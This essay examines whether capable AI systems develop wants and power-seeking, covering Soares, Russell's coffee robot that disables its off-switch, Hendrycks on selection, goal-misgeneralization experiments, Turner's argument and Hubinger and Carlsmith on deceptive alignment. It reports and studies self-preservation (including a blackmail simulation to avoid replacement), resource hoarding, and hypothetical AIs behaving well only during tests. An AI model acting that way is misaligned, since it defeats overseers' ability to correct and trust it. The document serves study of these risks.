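Rewarding a system for something doesn't guarantee that it will want that thing, as Turner argued, so perhaps a system could become very capable without wanting anything. The AI safety researcher Nate Soares thinks this is unlikely for systems that can carry out long tasks, such as large and novel engineering projects. In *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* (2023), he replied to people who found it reassuring that language models didn't seem to want much. He considered this more or less the same fact as AI still being poor at long tasks at the time.

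He uses "wanting" to mean a pattern of behaviour, not a feeling. A system wants an outcome in this sense if it brings the outcome about from many starting points and despite many obstacles. Nobody would normally say that a blender wants to blend apples, but the word would start to seem appropriate if the blender spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, loaded itself with apples and plugged itself in.

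Long tasks call for keeping the same target while changing the plan, because things go wrong. If a project will meet ten surprises and each could turn out in three ways, a complete plan made in advance would need 3¹⁰, or 59,049, branches. Making a new plan after each surprise is far easier. A system that switched targets whenever it hit an obstacle would rarely finish anything.

Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky repeated the claim in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The book's online *Resources for Chapter 3* state that AIs that can do impressive enough things will tend to want things.

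*The Road to Wanting*, another of the book's supplements, describes how wanting could develop gradually. A thermostat keeps a house warm, but if its thermometer sticks at a low reading, it will never turn the heater off. Some wasps are almost as inflexible. The entomologist Jean-Henri Fabre watched a digger wasp leave a cricket at the entrance to her burrow while she checked inside. When he moved the cricket a few inches away, she dragged it back and checked the burrow again, and he reported that he could repeat this forty times. A wasp in another colony seemed to catch on after two or three repetitions and took the cricket straight in. She was better at solving the problem, and she also looked more as if she wanted the cricket inside.

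This picture is persuasive, but part of the link comes from the definition. If wanting means reaching a target despite obstacles, then anything that completes a task full of obstacles will show some wanting. Soares admits that his point feels almost like a tautology.

Some early measurements fit the idea that intelligence and power-seeking share one root. *Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* proposes that persistence and adaptability come before success at long tasks. The researchers gave AI agents simple tests of such traits and compared the results with scores on SWE-bench, a set of software problems. One adaptability test had a correlation of 0.95 with those scores. But better models may do better on both, and an adaptability test doesn't measure whether an agent has a target of its own.

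Soares also argues that a system trained to get past obstacles would treat an attempt to shut it down as another obstacle. He adds that the system may want something other than what its designers trained it for, much as humans evolved wants that helped them reproduce and later invented birth control.

The argument is weakest here, because a system can persist against some obstacles and not others, like the delivery robot that also respected the technician's wishes. A later review of Soares's post suggests that an AI could want to finish a long task but want even more to act with integrity. The reviewer says Soares hadn't addressed this possibility, but doesn't claim it would be easy to achieve.

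The review also mentions several commenters' suggestion to keep humans involved and use AI to answer questions. For example, a charity could ask a program every morning which action would do most to eradicate a disease, and then carry out the answer. The charity and the program together would keep returning to the same target for years, and so would want it in Soares's sense. But the program would help just as readily if the charity asked about a different disease tomorrow. The program can therefore have the ability to handle a long task while the commitment to it comes from the people using it.

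This may not work for the hardest problems. In *How could a machine end up with its own priorities?*, also on the book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares allow that curing Alzheimer's disease might take only a few simple drug discoveries and not an especially driven AI. They think curing ageing would need a dogged, strategic one. They may be right, but they give no test for which problems need such an AI.

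### What comes first on this view

The pebble collector is an example of how the order might look in training. At first it moves more or less at random and isn't pursuing anything, although its designers have already set the reward. Then it learns to head for pebbles it can see, which is goal pursuit but takes little intelligence and brings little power. Learning about the tides makes it more intelligent, and learning to persuade people and run a company makes it both more intelligent and more powerful.

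If intelligence develops like this, goal pursuit explains how both intelligence and power-seeking arise. The agent can begin to gain power before it becomes brilliant, contrary to the intelligence-first view, and can become intelligent without first wanting control, contrary to Wissner-Gross's proposal. This leaves open why the agent seeks power. It might buy lorries only to move pebbles, or it might have found lorries useful so often that it now wants them for their own sake.

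Two effects of the same cause can sometimes be separated. Heavy rain fills a town's reservoir and floods its cellars, but residents can pump out the cellars without emptying the reservoir. leogao doubts that anyone can separate useful behaviour from dangerous behaviour in AI, because he thinks both come from the same kind of thinking. The locksmith example suggests that people, at least, can have a skill without the inclination to misuse it. But the locksmith's restraint depends on motives she didn't get from learning to pick locks, and a machine may not have those motives.

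## Why drives came first in animals, and whether machines inherit them

The locksmith wanted food, warmth and company as a baby, long before she could pick a lock. Evolution followed the same order. Her ancestors survived and reproduced for billions of years before any of them could plan, and every later mental ability developed in creatures that were already good at staying alive.

The lancet liver fluke, a parasite of cattle, manipulates another animal without planning. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) describes how the fluke infects an ant and makes it climb to the top of a blade of grass, where a grazing animal is likely to eat it. The fluke doesn't need to understand ants or cows. Flukes that steered ants upwards ended up in more cows and left more descendants, so the behaviour spread.

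Selection could do the same to the delivery robots in the four-ending example. Suppose 100 robots follow habits and can't plan. Ninety turn towards Off and ten towards Hub. Every evening somebody replaces the robots that are off with copies of the ones still running. The next morning all 100 turn towards Hub, though none of them has a map or knows why it turns that way. Unlike the earlier robot that followed the brightest light and reached Hub by luck, these robots go there because the same habit kept their predecessors running.

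Intelligence could spread among animals only if it helped them survive or reproduce. A gazelle that understood lions well would gain nothing from it if she had no inclination to run away. So drives came before intelligence in animals and help explain why it evolved, because without tendencies to eat, flee and mate, intelligence would have had nothing to improve.

Still, a mental ability may not have arisen for the purpose it serves now. In *Transitions in cognitive evolution*, Barron, Halina and Klein (2023) propose five major transitions in the evolution of animal nervous systems. They argue that selection for efficiency or robustness can change how a nervous system processes information, which can then make new types of cognition possible.

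The history of animals only partly supports Wissner-Gross. The first drives were specific, such as moving towards food and away from danger, and they sometimes reduce an animal's future options. A honeybee that stings a person to defend the hive usually dies. Natural selection favoured whatever left more copies of the bee's genes, and keeping options open was only one way to do that.

### Horns and elephants

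LeCun and Zador use this history to explain why people expect clever machines to be domineering. Our primate ancestors were often violent, and intelligence helped individuals among them gain status and reproduce, so we are used to seeing intelligence and dominance together. In their Scientific American article, they compare intelligence to horns, which can help an animal win a fight but don't make it want to fight.

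LeCun and Zador's best evidence comes from elephants. Female Asian elephants live in close, cooperative groups without a clear dominance hierarchy. Males often fight for dominance, because only the strongest can mate. The two sexes presumably don't differ much in intelligence, so LeCun and Zador suggest that dominance-seeking has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence.

The psychologist Steven Pinker makes a similar argument about people. Popular Science's *We're told to fear robots* presents his view that fears of a robot takeover confuse intelligence with a will to power. He has also jokingly offered women as an example of highly intelligent beings that didn't evolve into ruthless conquerors. The philosopher Maarten Boudry quotes the joke in an essay for Human Progress and adds in a footnote that women still have a survival instinct and won't let anyone tamper with their goals.

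That footnote points to a limit of the animal evidence. Elephants and people show that an intelligent creature needn't want to dominate others. But all the intelligent animals we know of look for food and try to stay alive, so we can't learn from them what intelligence would be like without those tendencies. Dominance is also narrower than power. A female elephant who walks to a distant water hole in a drought is securing a resource, whatever her rank in the herd.

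For machines, LeCun and Zador rely on their argument that AI never had to evolve a survival instinct.

### The coffee robot

The article set off a public argument in 2019 that included the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio. Russell replied with a small decision problem. A robot gets a reward only for fetching coffee. A person nearby might switch the robot off, but the robot can press a button that switches off the person. Even if the person is very unlikely to interfere, the robot's best policy is to press the button. The delivery robot locked out the technician for the same kind of reason.

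Zador objected that a real robot would risk retaliation if it attacked people. The delivery robot likewise left the door open when the technician scrapped robots that locked doors.

Russell's example shows that a machine can have a reason to disable someone without any instinct to survive or dominate. It doesn't show how often real machines would have such a reason, and Zador was right to press him on that, but a robot that spares people only because they might retaliate still isn't very safe.

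LeCun also argued that once the robot has delivered the coffee, it has no further reason to survive, and anyone can turn it off. This works for one cup, but a robot that has to keep an office supplied with coffee has a reason to stay on every day. LeCun thought designers would have to be extremely stupid to give a powerful machine an open-ended goal without safeguards, and he compared doing so to building cars without brakes.

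He also argued that instrumental goals must be much weaker than built-in ones, since orangutans are intelligent but don't try to dominate. Orangutans may have little to gain from dominating others, though, and instrumental goals can be very strong when a lot depends on them. For example, a man who hates the dentist will still go if his tooth hurts enough.

The discussion then turned to whether people can be trusted to choose good objectives. LeCun mentioned that Facebook, where he worked, had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier. Russell said this proved his point, because the company had given the wrong objective to a system that reached billions of people. LeCun considered this normal, since people had noticed bad side effects and changed the objective, as they do with laws. He expected machines to be easier to correct than people because engineers can modify them directly.

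The article had argued that machines wouldn't seek dominance because they never evolved a survival instinct. By this stage LeCun was instead arguing that sensible designers would add safeguards and fix mistakes. That may be true, but it implies that a machine with no evolutionary history could need safeguards.

Bengio thought the disagreement was essentially about whether people could give machines the right values. He suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9 percent chance of success, while Russell wasn't willing to take the remaining risk. Bengio also worried that as machines became more powerful, mistakes would do more harm and people would have less time to correct them.

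LeCun considered much of this premature. He wrote that until somebody had at least the beginnings of a design for autonomous AI, those debating it were "arguing about the sex of angels" (quoted in The Next Web, *Why Facebook’s AI guru isn’t scared of killer robots*, 2019). This was a reasonable complaint in 2019, but developers have since built agents that can work towards a goal for hours, so the question is less remote now.

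### Creatures and resources

In *The Resource Frame*, the engineer Eric Drexler (2026) defends the separability view more carefully, by looking at how people make AI systems. He argues that most people think about AI in a "creature frame". They expect any intelligent system to have its own goals, protect itself and resist constraints, because every intelligent being they have met was an animal. He prefers a "resource frame", in which intelligence is a pool of abilities that people can shape, combine and direct.

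His main argument is that evolution and machine learning select different things. Evolution selects whole organisms by whether they reproduce. Machine learning adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to reduce its errors on training tasks. Researchers also choose the designs, training methods and data that work best. Neither the adjustments nor the choices require a particular system to have kept itself running.

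Failure also has different effects in evolution and in training. An antelope that dies young contributes nothing more to its species' future, but a half-trained model's bad answer shows how to adjust its parameters, which helps to build the next version. Evolution can't copy wings from birds to bats, but developers can copy a good idea from another laboratory's system.

Drexler lists five things that organisms need and AI systems can do without:

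| Feature | Why organisms need it | Why AI can do without it |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduction | A species dies out without it | People can build and copy the system |
| Self-modification | Organisms have to grow, heal and learn | Developers can update the system |
| Continuous existence | Death ends an organism's contribution to evolution | People can start the system when they need it |
| Acting in the world | Organisms must act to survive | The system can wait and respond to requests |
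| Goals that organise every ability | Abilities exist because they served survival and reproduction | The system can learn abilities without having goals of its own |

This list is convincing evidence that intelligence doesn't require an animal's drives. But features that intelligence doesn't require can still be useful. For example, a company that wants an AI to manage a building project for a year will probably want it to remember what it is doing and act without waiting for a request.

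Drexler accepts that long tasks require some continuity, but he thinks only knowledge and skills have to last. In "fleet learning", for example, many copies of a system share what each has learned, so little is lost when one copy stops. This is a good reason to doubt that each copy would try to preserve itself. But if the copies shared a goal, they could still have a reason to protect the fleet.

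Drexler also points out that Bostrom's convergence argument applies only to systems that act on final goals, a condition many people forget. A system that only reasons about a goal, like the language model that wrote a business plan in Carlsmith's example, doesn't meet this condition. Drexler considers the argument correct when its conditions hold.

In a footnote, he lists several ways those conditions could arise. Systems can become goal-directed or self-preserving through reinforcement learning in an environment, training on human behaviour, or designs that maintain goals over time. He also mentions companies that use AI to maximise profit, which he considers worse. He notes that a system trained by reinforcement learning to win a game isn't trained to want to play often, or even at all, although training can produce motives its designers didn't intend.

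Drexler calls these risks "contingent", meaning that they depend on particular choices and conditions. This is true, but the risks can still be common because developers make those choices all the time. They train language models on human writing and often use reinforcement learning to make them better at long tasks.

He also thinks his opponents have the harder case to prove, because they have to show that every sufficiently capable AI would become a dangerous agent, while he only has to show that some designs would not. He is right if the question is whether intelligence requires a drive for power. But someone worried about catastrophe only needs to show that somebody is likely to build a dangerous system, which could happen even if safe designs exist.

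### Motives copied from people

Imitation is the exception that most weakens LeCun and Zador's original argument. Language models learn from human writing. People write about ambition, jealousy, revenge and the fear of death, and a model that learns to predict their writing has to learn how people with those motives think. Evolution can therefore influence a language model through its training data, even though the model itself didn't evolve.

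In animals, drives evolved long before planning, but a language model trained on human writing can learn to represent both from the same text. A story about a prisoner's escape, for example, contains information about locks, guards and tunnels, and also about wanting to get out.

Boudry doubts that anything like a motive is involved. In a simulation he discusses in Human Progress, the AI model Claude played an email agent at a fictional company. It discovered that an executive who planned to replace it was having an affair, and threatened to expose him unless he cancelled the plan. Boudry thinks Claude was continuing a story. The set-up was full of hints of blackmail, and a model placed in a story about corporate intrigue tends to behave like one of its characters.

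This explanation of the test is plausible, but an agent that is only imitating human deception can still do harm. Boudry agrees that this ability is a concern, and he advises against giving today's agents unrestricted access to email and bank accounts.

In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry distinguishes the narrow targets of computer programs from the goals of evolved creatures, which persist from one situation to the next and are tied to a sense of self. He argues that deception in the biological sense also requires a deceiver with a stake in the outcome. A moth whose markings fool a bird has a stake because its genes become more common if the trick works. A language model's future doesn't depend in this way on whether it fools anyone.

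The difference is real, but it matters less for risk than Boudry suggests. Russell's coffee robot has no genes and may never have a successor, but it could still have a reason to mislead someone who would otherwise switch it off before it fetched the coffee.

Drexler thinks motives that a model picks up from human writing should be easier to change than an animal's basic drives, because they appear only in certain contexts. He may be right about today's models, but imitation can also produce lasting motives. A girl who learns to fear dogs by watching her mother may still cross the road to avoid them 40 years later, and we wouldn't say she is only imitating her mother's fear. To find out whether a model has a lasting motive, researchers would have to test whether the behaviour continues in situations unlike those in the stories the model learned from.

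### Breeding machines

Hendrycks argues that AI systems could also undergo natural selection themselves, a route from evolution to machines that doesn't depend on human writing. Selection requires only that individuals vary, that later ones resemble earlier ones, and that some variants spread more than others. AI systems already differ, developers base new ones on old ones, and customers adopt some more widely than others.

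A company is more likely to keep an AI that is deeply entangled in its daily work than one that is easy to switch off. Hendrycks expects this selection process to favour weak scruples too. An AI with the rule "don't get caught breaking the law" has more options than one with the rule "don't break the law", so it will sometimes make more money, and its owner's competitors may copy it. This can happen without anyone wanting a selfish AI or the AI intending to spread.

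In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich (2024) reply that this selection is very different from selection in the wild. People decide which AI systems to build, copy and release, much as breeders decide which dogs will have puppies. Many dog breeds became gentle and obedient because people killed aggressive dogs or stopped them from breeding. This breeding met all three of Hendrycks's conditions and produced the opposite of selfishness.

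If the owner of the 100 delivery robots prefers ones that go quietly to the cupboard at the end of a shift, she can copy those and scrap the rest. The next morning, all 100 turn towards Off. The robots still vary and pass on their habits, and only the rule for choosing which ones to copy has changed.

So Hendrycks has to show both that selection will happen and that it will reward selfishness. Boudry and Friederich think he moves from a broad definition of natural selection, which includes dog breeding, to conclusions that hold only when nobody guides the selection. They also point out that competition can make a product safer. Airlines compete for passengers who care about safety, and flying has become much safer.

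Their comparison with breeding has limits, some of which they mention. Domesticated animals aren't necessarily safe, since people breed some dogs to attack, and armies may want AI systems that do the same. Breeders also get results they didn't want, such as poisonous varieties of potato. And customers may never find out that an AI misled them, whereas passengers hear about plane crashes.

Boudry and Friederich also consider an AI that understands how people are selecting it and pretends to be docile. They answer that such an AI would already have to be selfish, so its deception can't explain how selfishness arose. This works against a purely evolutionary argument, but an AI could also pretend to be docile in order to achieve a goal other than its own interests. The delivery robot that locked the corridor door did so only to deliver its parcel, and it would have had the same reason to hide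 its plan from an inspector. Boudry and Friederich explicitly leave instrumental convergence out of their paper, so they don't answer this version of the objection.

The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels think breeding could go wrong even without deception. After Boudry commented on their 2026 warning about "evolvable AI", they argued in *Reply to Boudry* (2026) that people will have to judge complex AI systems by their outward behaviour, so rare, catastrophic failures will be difficult to find. If a system fails disastrously once in 100,000 uses, a developer who tests it 10,000 times has about a 90 percent chance of never seeing that failure. If a million customers then each use it once, there will be about ten disasters on average.

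Boudry replies that dog breeders also judged dogs by their outward behaviour for thousands of years, without knowing anything about genetics. That mostly worked, but a breeder who missed something usually had one bad dog, whereas a software company can distribute the same mistake to all its customers in an afternoon.

The two sides agree that it would be risky for people to lose control of how AI systems are copied. Domestic animals that escape and breed by themselves go feral, and Boudry and Friederich accept that AI systems could likewise become selfish and dangerous if they competed and copied themselves without supervision. Müller and colleagues cite reports that AI systems have already copied themselves without explicit instructions, though they say the copying didn't result from evolution. Boudry supports their proposal to ban the release of self-replicating agents. Rana and Singh (2026),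 in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, add that regulators will need measurable criteria to tell controlled breeding from open competition.

### Traits nobody selected

A small experiment shows how selection can change something that nobody was trying to change. Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, gave populations of 20 AI agents difficult arithmetic problems. All the agents used the same language model and differed only in their written instructions. The researchers replaced each bankrupt agent with one whose instructions were an altered copy of a successful agent's.

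In one market, agents earned 100 units for any answer and paid a fine of 500 for a wrong one. Average accuracy rose from 37 to 94 percent over 25 rounds. Another market had no fine for wrong answers, but agents paid one unit for each token (a piece of text, often part of a word) they wrote. They initially wrote about 309 tokens per problem, so a typical agent lost more than 200 units a round and used up its initial 1,000 units in five rounds. The survivors' descendants wrote much less, and accuracy fell to 10 percent.

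The agents in the second market became less accurate even though nobody had paid for wrong answers. Selection for short answers also removed the written working, which helps the model do arithmetic. The agents couldn't have planned this, since they didn't know the payment rules and had no memory of earlier rounds. When Pilgrim and colleagues replaced agents at random, accuracy rose to 67 percent, though with only ten runs this could have been chance.

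The experiment didn't test power-seeking, and the researchers chose two traits they already knew were linked. For something similar to happen with power-seeking, it would have to be linked to a trait that developers or customers want. Persistence is a plausible candidate, because customers like an agent that doesn't give up when something goes wrong, and some of the habits that make it persistent might also make it difficult to stop. This would need to be tested, and dog breeders seem to have sometimes produced persistence without that problem. A good sheepdog will chase a stray sheep across a hillside and still come back when the farmer whistles.

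LeCun and Zador's comparison with horns still holds after all of these objections. Intelligence doesn't include a wish to dominate, and machines have no ancestors that had to fight for mates. But capable agents could still seek power even if nobody put survival or power into their training objective. Russell's robot had only the objective of fetching coffee, and that gave it a reason to avoid being switched off, since it couldn't fetch coffee while off.

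## How training can turn a means into a final goal

Suppose Russell's coffee robot learned its job by trial and error over thousands of mornings, and on every successful morning it first made sure that nobody could switch it off. It might finish training with the goal of delivering coffee and the knowledge that it must stay on to do so. Or staying on might become a goal in itself, much as money did for Allport's miser, and the robot would keep people from switching it off even when nobody wanted coffee anymore.

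In that case the robot would have intrinsic power-seeking, although nobody had built it in and no ancestors had passed it on.

### What reinforcement strengthens

A reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts an agent's network to make actions more likely when they are followed by a better score than expected. This strengthens whatever computation produced those actions, so a careful plan and a crude rule get the same boost if they lead to the same actions.

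Suppose the delivery robot in the four-ending example trains by taking parcels to X, Y and Z, and every successful trip goes through Hub. The robot could earn a perfect score by learning to work out the route for each parcel, or by learning to get to Hub first and deal with the parcel afterwards.

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019) gives a similar example with a lamp. A system scores points when the lamp is on, and the only way to turn it on is to press a button and wait ten seconds. A system whose goal is light and a system whose goal is button presses will both press as often as they can. The delay before the points arrive is a sign that the lamp earns them, but training selects systems by their behavior, and these two behave the same way.

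Wanting the means for its own sake can even be an advantage, because it saves thinking. Hubinger and colleagues point out that a child who cared only about spreading her genes would have to work out that a stubbed toe might slightly reduce her chances of having children twenty years later. Children evolved to dislike pain instead. Training could produce the same kind of shortcut, though it works only while the means reliably leads to the end. Hubinger and colleagues expect it to be most useful in complicated environments, where working out consequences takes the most computation.

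Power is a good candidate for such a shortcut. If it helps with most goals, as Turner's theorems suggest for simple environments, it will repeatedly precede success in many different tasks. For example, an agent trained on hundreds of jobs may need a glue gun for two of them but spare money for nearly all of them.

### Keys and chests

The best-known demonstration that an agent can learn to keep pursuing a means after it stops being useful comes from a small video game. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) put an agent in a maze with keys and chests. The agent picks up a key by reaching it, and opens a chest by reaching it with a key, which uses up the key. Only opening chests earns a reward.

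The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys. With three keys and six chests, for example, the agent can open at most three chests, so every key is worth finding. The researchers then tested the agent in mazes with twice as many keys as chests. With six keys and three chests, it needs only three keys, and fetching more delays the reward.

The agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Occasionally it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the keys it already had, which the game displayed in the top right corner of the screen. Langosco and colleagues describe its goal as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. They think this goal may have been easier to learn because keys provide more frequent feedback than chests.

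A key is a minor form of power, since it is useful only for what it opens. But the experiment doesn't show that the agent valued keys the way the miser values money. The researchers inferred the agent's goal from its movements, and they accept that other goals might explain them. The agent's attempts to reach the displayed keys also suggest something cruder than a wish to own keys, because it already owned those.

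More varied training can prevent this kind of mistake. In CoinRun, another game in the same paper, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. The agent learned to run to the end and generally ignored a coin placed anywhere else. When 2 percent of the training levels had the coin in a random place, agents became much better at going for the coin. Shah and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, reproduced the error and then varied the coin's position within the last fifth of the level. The agent trained this way could find coins anywhere.

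A few exceptions won't always be enough, and *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) explains why mathematically. Training usually stops at a policy close to the best one. Suppose it stops within 1 percent of the best possible score, and only one training maze in 200 contains useless keys. An agent that always hoards keys then loses at most 0.5 percent of the score, so training may never correct it.

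They propose adding a second program that looks for the mazes where the agent falls furthest short of what it could have scored, and training the agent on those. An agent that hoards keys would then face many mazes full of useless keys. They prove that an idealised version of this method prevents the error, as long as the designers can create mazes that expose it and score them correctly. In their experiments, the practical versions made the error less common but didn't always remove it.

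It is easy to design a maze with useless keys, but harder to design a realistic job in which spare money or computing power is useless, because the agent could nearly always find some use for it. However, hoarding usually has drawbacks, and if the training score reflects them, an agent that hoards too much will score worse than one that doesn't.

### Do capable models make the same mistake?

Thorstad doubts that we can learn much about advanced AI from examples like keys and chests, because they involve very simple systems. He argues that systems, like people, make fewer mistakes of this kind as they become more capable and encounter a broader range of situations. When he asked the language model GPT-4o whether it would collect keys without opening chests, its answer gave reasons why that would be a poor strategy.

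GPT-4o's answer is evidence of what it has learned, but it may not act accordingly, just as a person can explain why they should stop looking at their phone and still keep doing it.

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) showed GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI language model, a map of a maze and asked it to reach a goal square one step at a time. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When they removed the door and left the key, the model still reached the goal in 98.9 percent of runs, but it picked up the useless key in 17 percent, and three quarters of its wrong moves were towards the key. In mazes with two equally short routes and a key on one of them, it picked up the key about two-thirds of the time.

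So a modern model can be drawn to a useless means, though usually not enough to stop it from finishing the task. The cause is unclear. Arghal and colleagues didn't train the model to collect keys. It may have learned from its training text that keys usually matter in mazes, or their instructions, which explained what keys and doors do, may have influenced it.

### Turner's argument

In 2024 Turner argued that training could make AI agents seek power for its own sake. His argument has six premises:

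1. People will set up AI systems to carry out tasks independently and reliably.
2. This process will reinforce behaviour that gets tasks done reliably, and the behaviour will carry over to new situations.
3. Many tasks involve seeking power.
4. The AI will complete these tasks by seeking power.
5. Training will therefore reinforce its power-seeking actions again and again.
6. The parts of the network that training strengthens will tend to favour power for the AI itself, and not just for the user.

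He concludes that the AI will seek power for itself when it can. He calls this "likely" in one version and gives it "a decent chance" in another.

The sixth premise is the weakest, because it combines two changes that the other premises don't support. The AI goes from valuing power as a means to valuing it as an end, and from getting power for the user to getting it for itself. An agent that has rented servers for a thousand customers may have learned to rent them whenever a customer needs them. Even if it came to value acquiring servers as an end, it might value acquiring them for customers rather than for itself. Turner accepts that a good motive and a bad one could lead to the same actions in training, and that reinforcing those actions could strengthen either motive. He therefore hopes for training methods that respond to what happens inside the network as well as to results.

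He compares this to flattery by chatbots. People train chatbots to give answers that people approve of, and flattery often wins approval, so training may strengthen a tendency to flatter along with the ability to answer. This explanation of the flattery is also only his hypothesis.

In a mild case, an agent might reserve slightly more computing power than it needs, or keep a little of the money it makes for its user. In a more dangerous case, it might copy itself to another machine in case something happens to the original, and say that this is in the user's interests. Turner doesn't think such an agent would need a long-term plan or a dislike of people. It might care about them a great deal and still keep taking a bit more power "just in case".

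He predicted that AI agents would be easier to steer towards power than towards other goals, and that they would seek power in situations unlike their training, in ways that didn't seem to belong to any larger plan. He admitted that both predictions were vague, but he expected them to apply to systems built within three years.

### A habit or a desire?

One commenter saw no difference between this and ordinary instrumental power-seeking. An agent that has to handle unpredictable requests from huge numbers of people should keep some savings and spare computing power, just as people buy insurance without knowing what will go wrong. The commenter also pointed out that every agent has to stop deliberating at some level and act, and that an action can still serve a purpose without deliberation at that level, as when a muscle contracts in response to a signal.

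According to another commenter's paraphrase, Turner replied that he was describing a desire of the whole agent, which would seek power even without a larger plan that required it. He was not referring to small parts of the network carrying out the power-seeking in such a plan.

This separates the two ideas, but his predictions don't separate them very well. The commenter thought both predictions had already come true, since language models are easy to steer and often follow useful rules of thumb without a larger plan. But the first prediction is that models should be easier to steer towards power than towards other goals, so general ease of steering doesn't confirm it. To test it, researchers would have to push a model equally hard towards power and towards another goal that was just as common in its training. The second prediction could hold whether the model has a desire or only a prudent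 habit.

A better test would offer the agent power that can't help with anything. Suppose the delivery robot has one last parcel, for X, before the building closes for good. Builders have added a door straight from Start to X, and the robot knows all this. Going to Hub first now wastes time, even as a precaution. In a second version, rubble also blocks the usual corridor to Hub, but the robot can still take a longer route there.

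| What the robot learned | Usual corridor open | Usual corridor blocked |
|---|---|---|
| To want the parcel delivered | Goes straight to X | Goes straight to X |
| A habit of taking the corridor to Hub | Goes to Hub first | Gets stuck at the rubble |
| To want to be at Hub | Goes to Hub first | Takes the longer route to Hub |

The robot that plans responds differently from the other two when the corridor is open. The rubble then shows which of those two has a habit and which has a desire, because a robot that wants to be at Hub will find a new way there, like the man who walks somewhere else when the bakery moves.

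Researchers could run a similar test on a language model agent by giving it one last job, telling it that everything will be deleted that evening, and offering it extra computing power at a small price. They would also need to check whether it does other pointless things, such as writing a progress report that nobody will read. If the agent does both, it may be repeating familiar steps, and its behaviour wouldn't be evidence of a particular attachment to power.

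### Narrow training with wide effects

Turner's argument also requires that what training strengthens in some tasks carries over to very different ones. Betley and colleagues found that further training on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, can make a language model behave badly in unrelated tasks, which researchers call emergent misalignment.

*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that after extra training on risky financial data, Llama-3.3-70B's rate of misaligned answers rose from 0 to 40.7 percent. Its score on a separate honesty test fell from 56.3 to 46.2 percent. The researchers then adjusted the model's internal activity in a direction they had linked with honesty before the extra training. This reduced the misaligned rate to between 20 and 25 percent, depending on the method.

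The kind of bad behaviour depends on the training. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reviews earlier work which found that models trained on insecure code tend to seek control and violate privacy, whereas models trained on incorrect advice tend to make harmful recommendations.

Training on insecure code led the model to seek control, even though writing that code didn't require it to gain any power. The result is therefore poor evidence for Turner's mechanism, in which an agent comes to value power after using it successfully many times. The extra training may instead bring out a type of character that the model had already learned from human writing, such as a programmer who doesn't care whom he harms.

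Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) give this explanation some support in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*. They found that the misalignment was broad but uneven across questions. The model's internal activity on each question before the narrow training partly predicted whether that question would produce misalignment, so the result depends on the starting model as well as on the new examples. But *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* notes that researchers have tested the competing explanations on different models and data, and treats the cause as an open question.

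### Before or after a model understands its training

The motives an AI ends up with may also depend on when it learns that people are training it. Hubinger and colleagues distinguish two ways a system can take in its designers' objective. It can adopt the objective as its own goal, or it can learn the objective as a fact about the world while keeping a different goal.

They illustrate the danger with a robot on a small grid. The designers want it to go to corner A, but it wants to go to corner B. It will make five runs, and the designers will correct it only during the first two. If it goes to B on the first run, the designers will change its goal, and it will reach B only once. If it goes to A on the first two runs, it can go to B on the other three. A robot that knows all this will do what the designers want until the corrections stop.

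For this to happen, the robot must care about later runs, understand what the designers are selecting for, and expect the corrections to end. The outcome therefore depends partly on whether the robot understands its situation before the designers finish correcting it. It may, because current training methods change a network only slightly after each mistake, while a system that can remember earlier runs may learn quickly what is happening. The researchers call this analysis speculative.

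Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023) examines the order in more detail, focusing on goals that reach beyond an "episode", the period whose results training directly pressures a model to care about. In one example, an AI trains on separate games in which it collects gold coins. If it doesn't know that other games exist, wanting coins now and wanting coins for ever may lead to the same behaviour, so training could produce either goal. An AI that wants coins for ever may later learn how training works and realise that it should please its trainers until they can no longer change it.

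A scientific AI might instead understand its training first, and not exploit that knowledge for some time. Its goals could keep changing until it wanted to understand as much of the universe as possible, and only then would it have a reason to deliberately behave as training rewards.

Carlsmith also considers whether training could produce a long-range goal because the AI understands training. Suppose a model is curious only about the present task, and its curiosity sometimes lowers its score. If it became curious about the distant future, it might start earning high scores to survive training, so training would favour the change. But training works in tiny steps, each of which has to improve the score, and slightly more far-sighted curiosity may not improve it. Similarly, if a man mostly wants to spend this weekend with his family, no tiny change to his brain would make him devote his life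 to the distant future. Carlsmith doesn't rule this route out, since small steps sometimes lead further than people expect.

Corrective training is much more reliable before the AI understands that it is being trained. Trainers can offer the coin collector more coins later if it gives up some now, and train against accepting. An AI that knows nothing about training will accept the trade and reveal its goal, but one that understands the test may refuse in order to keep its goal.

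The difference also affects whether an AI comes to seek power as a means or as an end. For example, an AI might manage a laboratory's computers and train on jobs that last a day.

Suppose an AI knows about jobs and machines but nothing about the engineers who adjust it. Jobs fail less often when it has reserved spare machines, so training reinforces this habit, and the AI comes to want spare machines for their own sake. The engineers can still correct this by giving it jobs where spare machines are expensive and useless. If they don't, the AI may later learn that they disapprove of hoarding. It then has a reason to release its spare machines during tests and hoard them afterwards, because good work has become a way to keep the machines.

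Now suppose it learns how the engineers score it before it has any liking for spare machines. It can work out, job by job, whether reserving a machine will help. This reasoning already earns good scores, so a direct liking for machines would add little to them. If it later wants as many experiments finished as possible over the coming decades, it may still mislead the engineers and collect machines, but it would want the machines for the experiments.

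Both AIs could look equally obedient in training and equally greedy later. But if another laboratory took over all the experiments and was certain to finish them, only the AI that learned to like the machines first would try to keep them, because the AI that understood its training first would have no further use for them.

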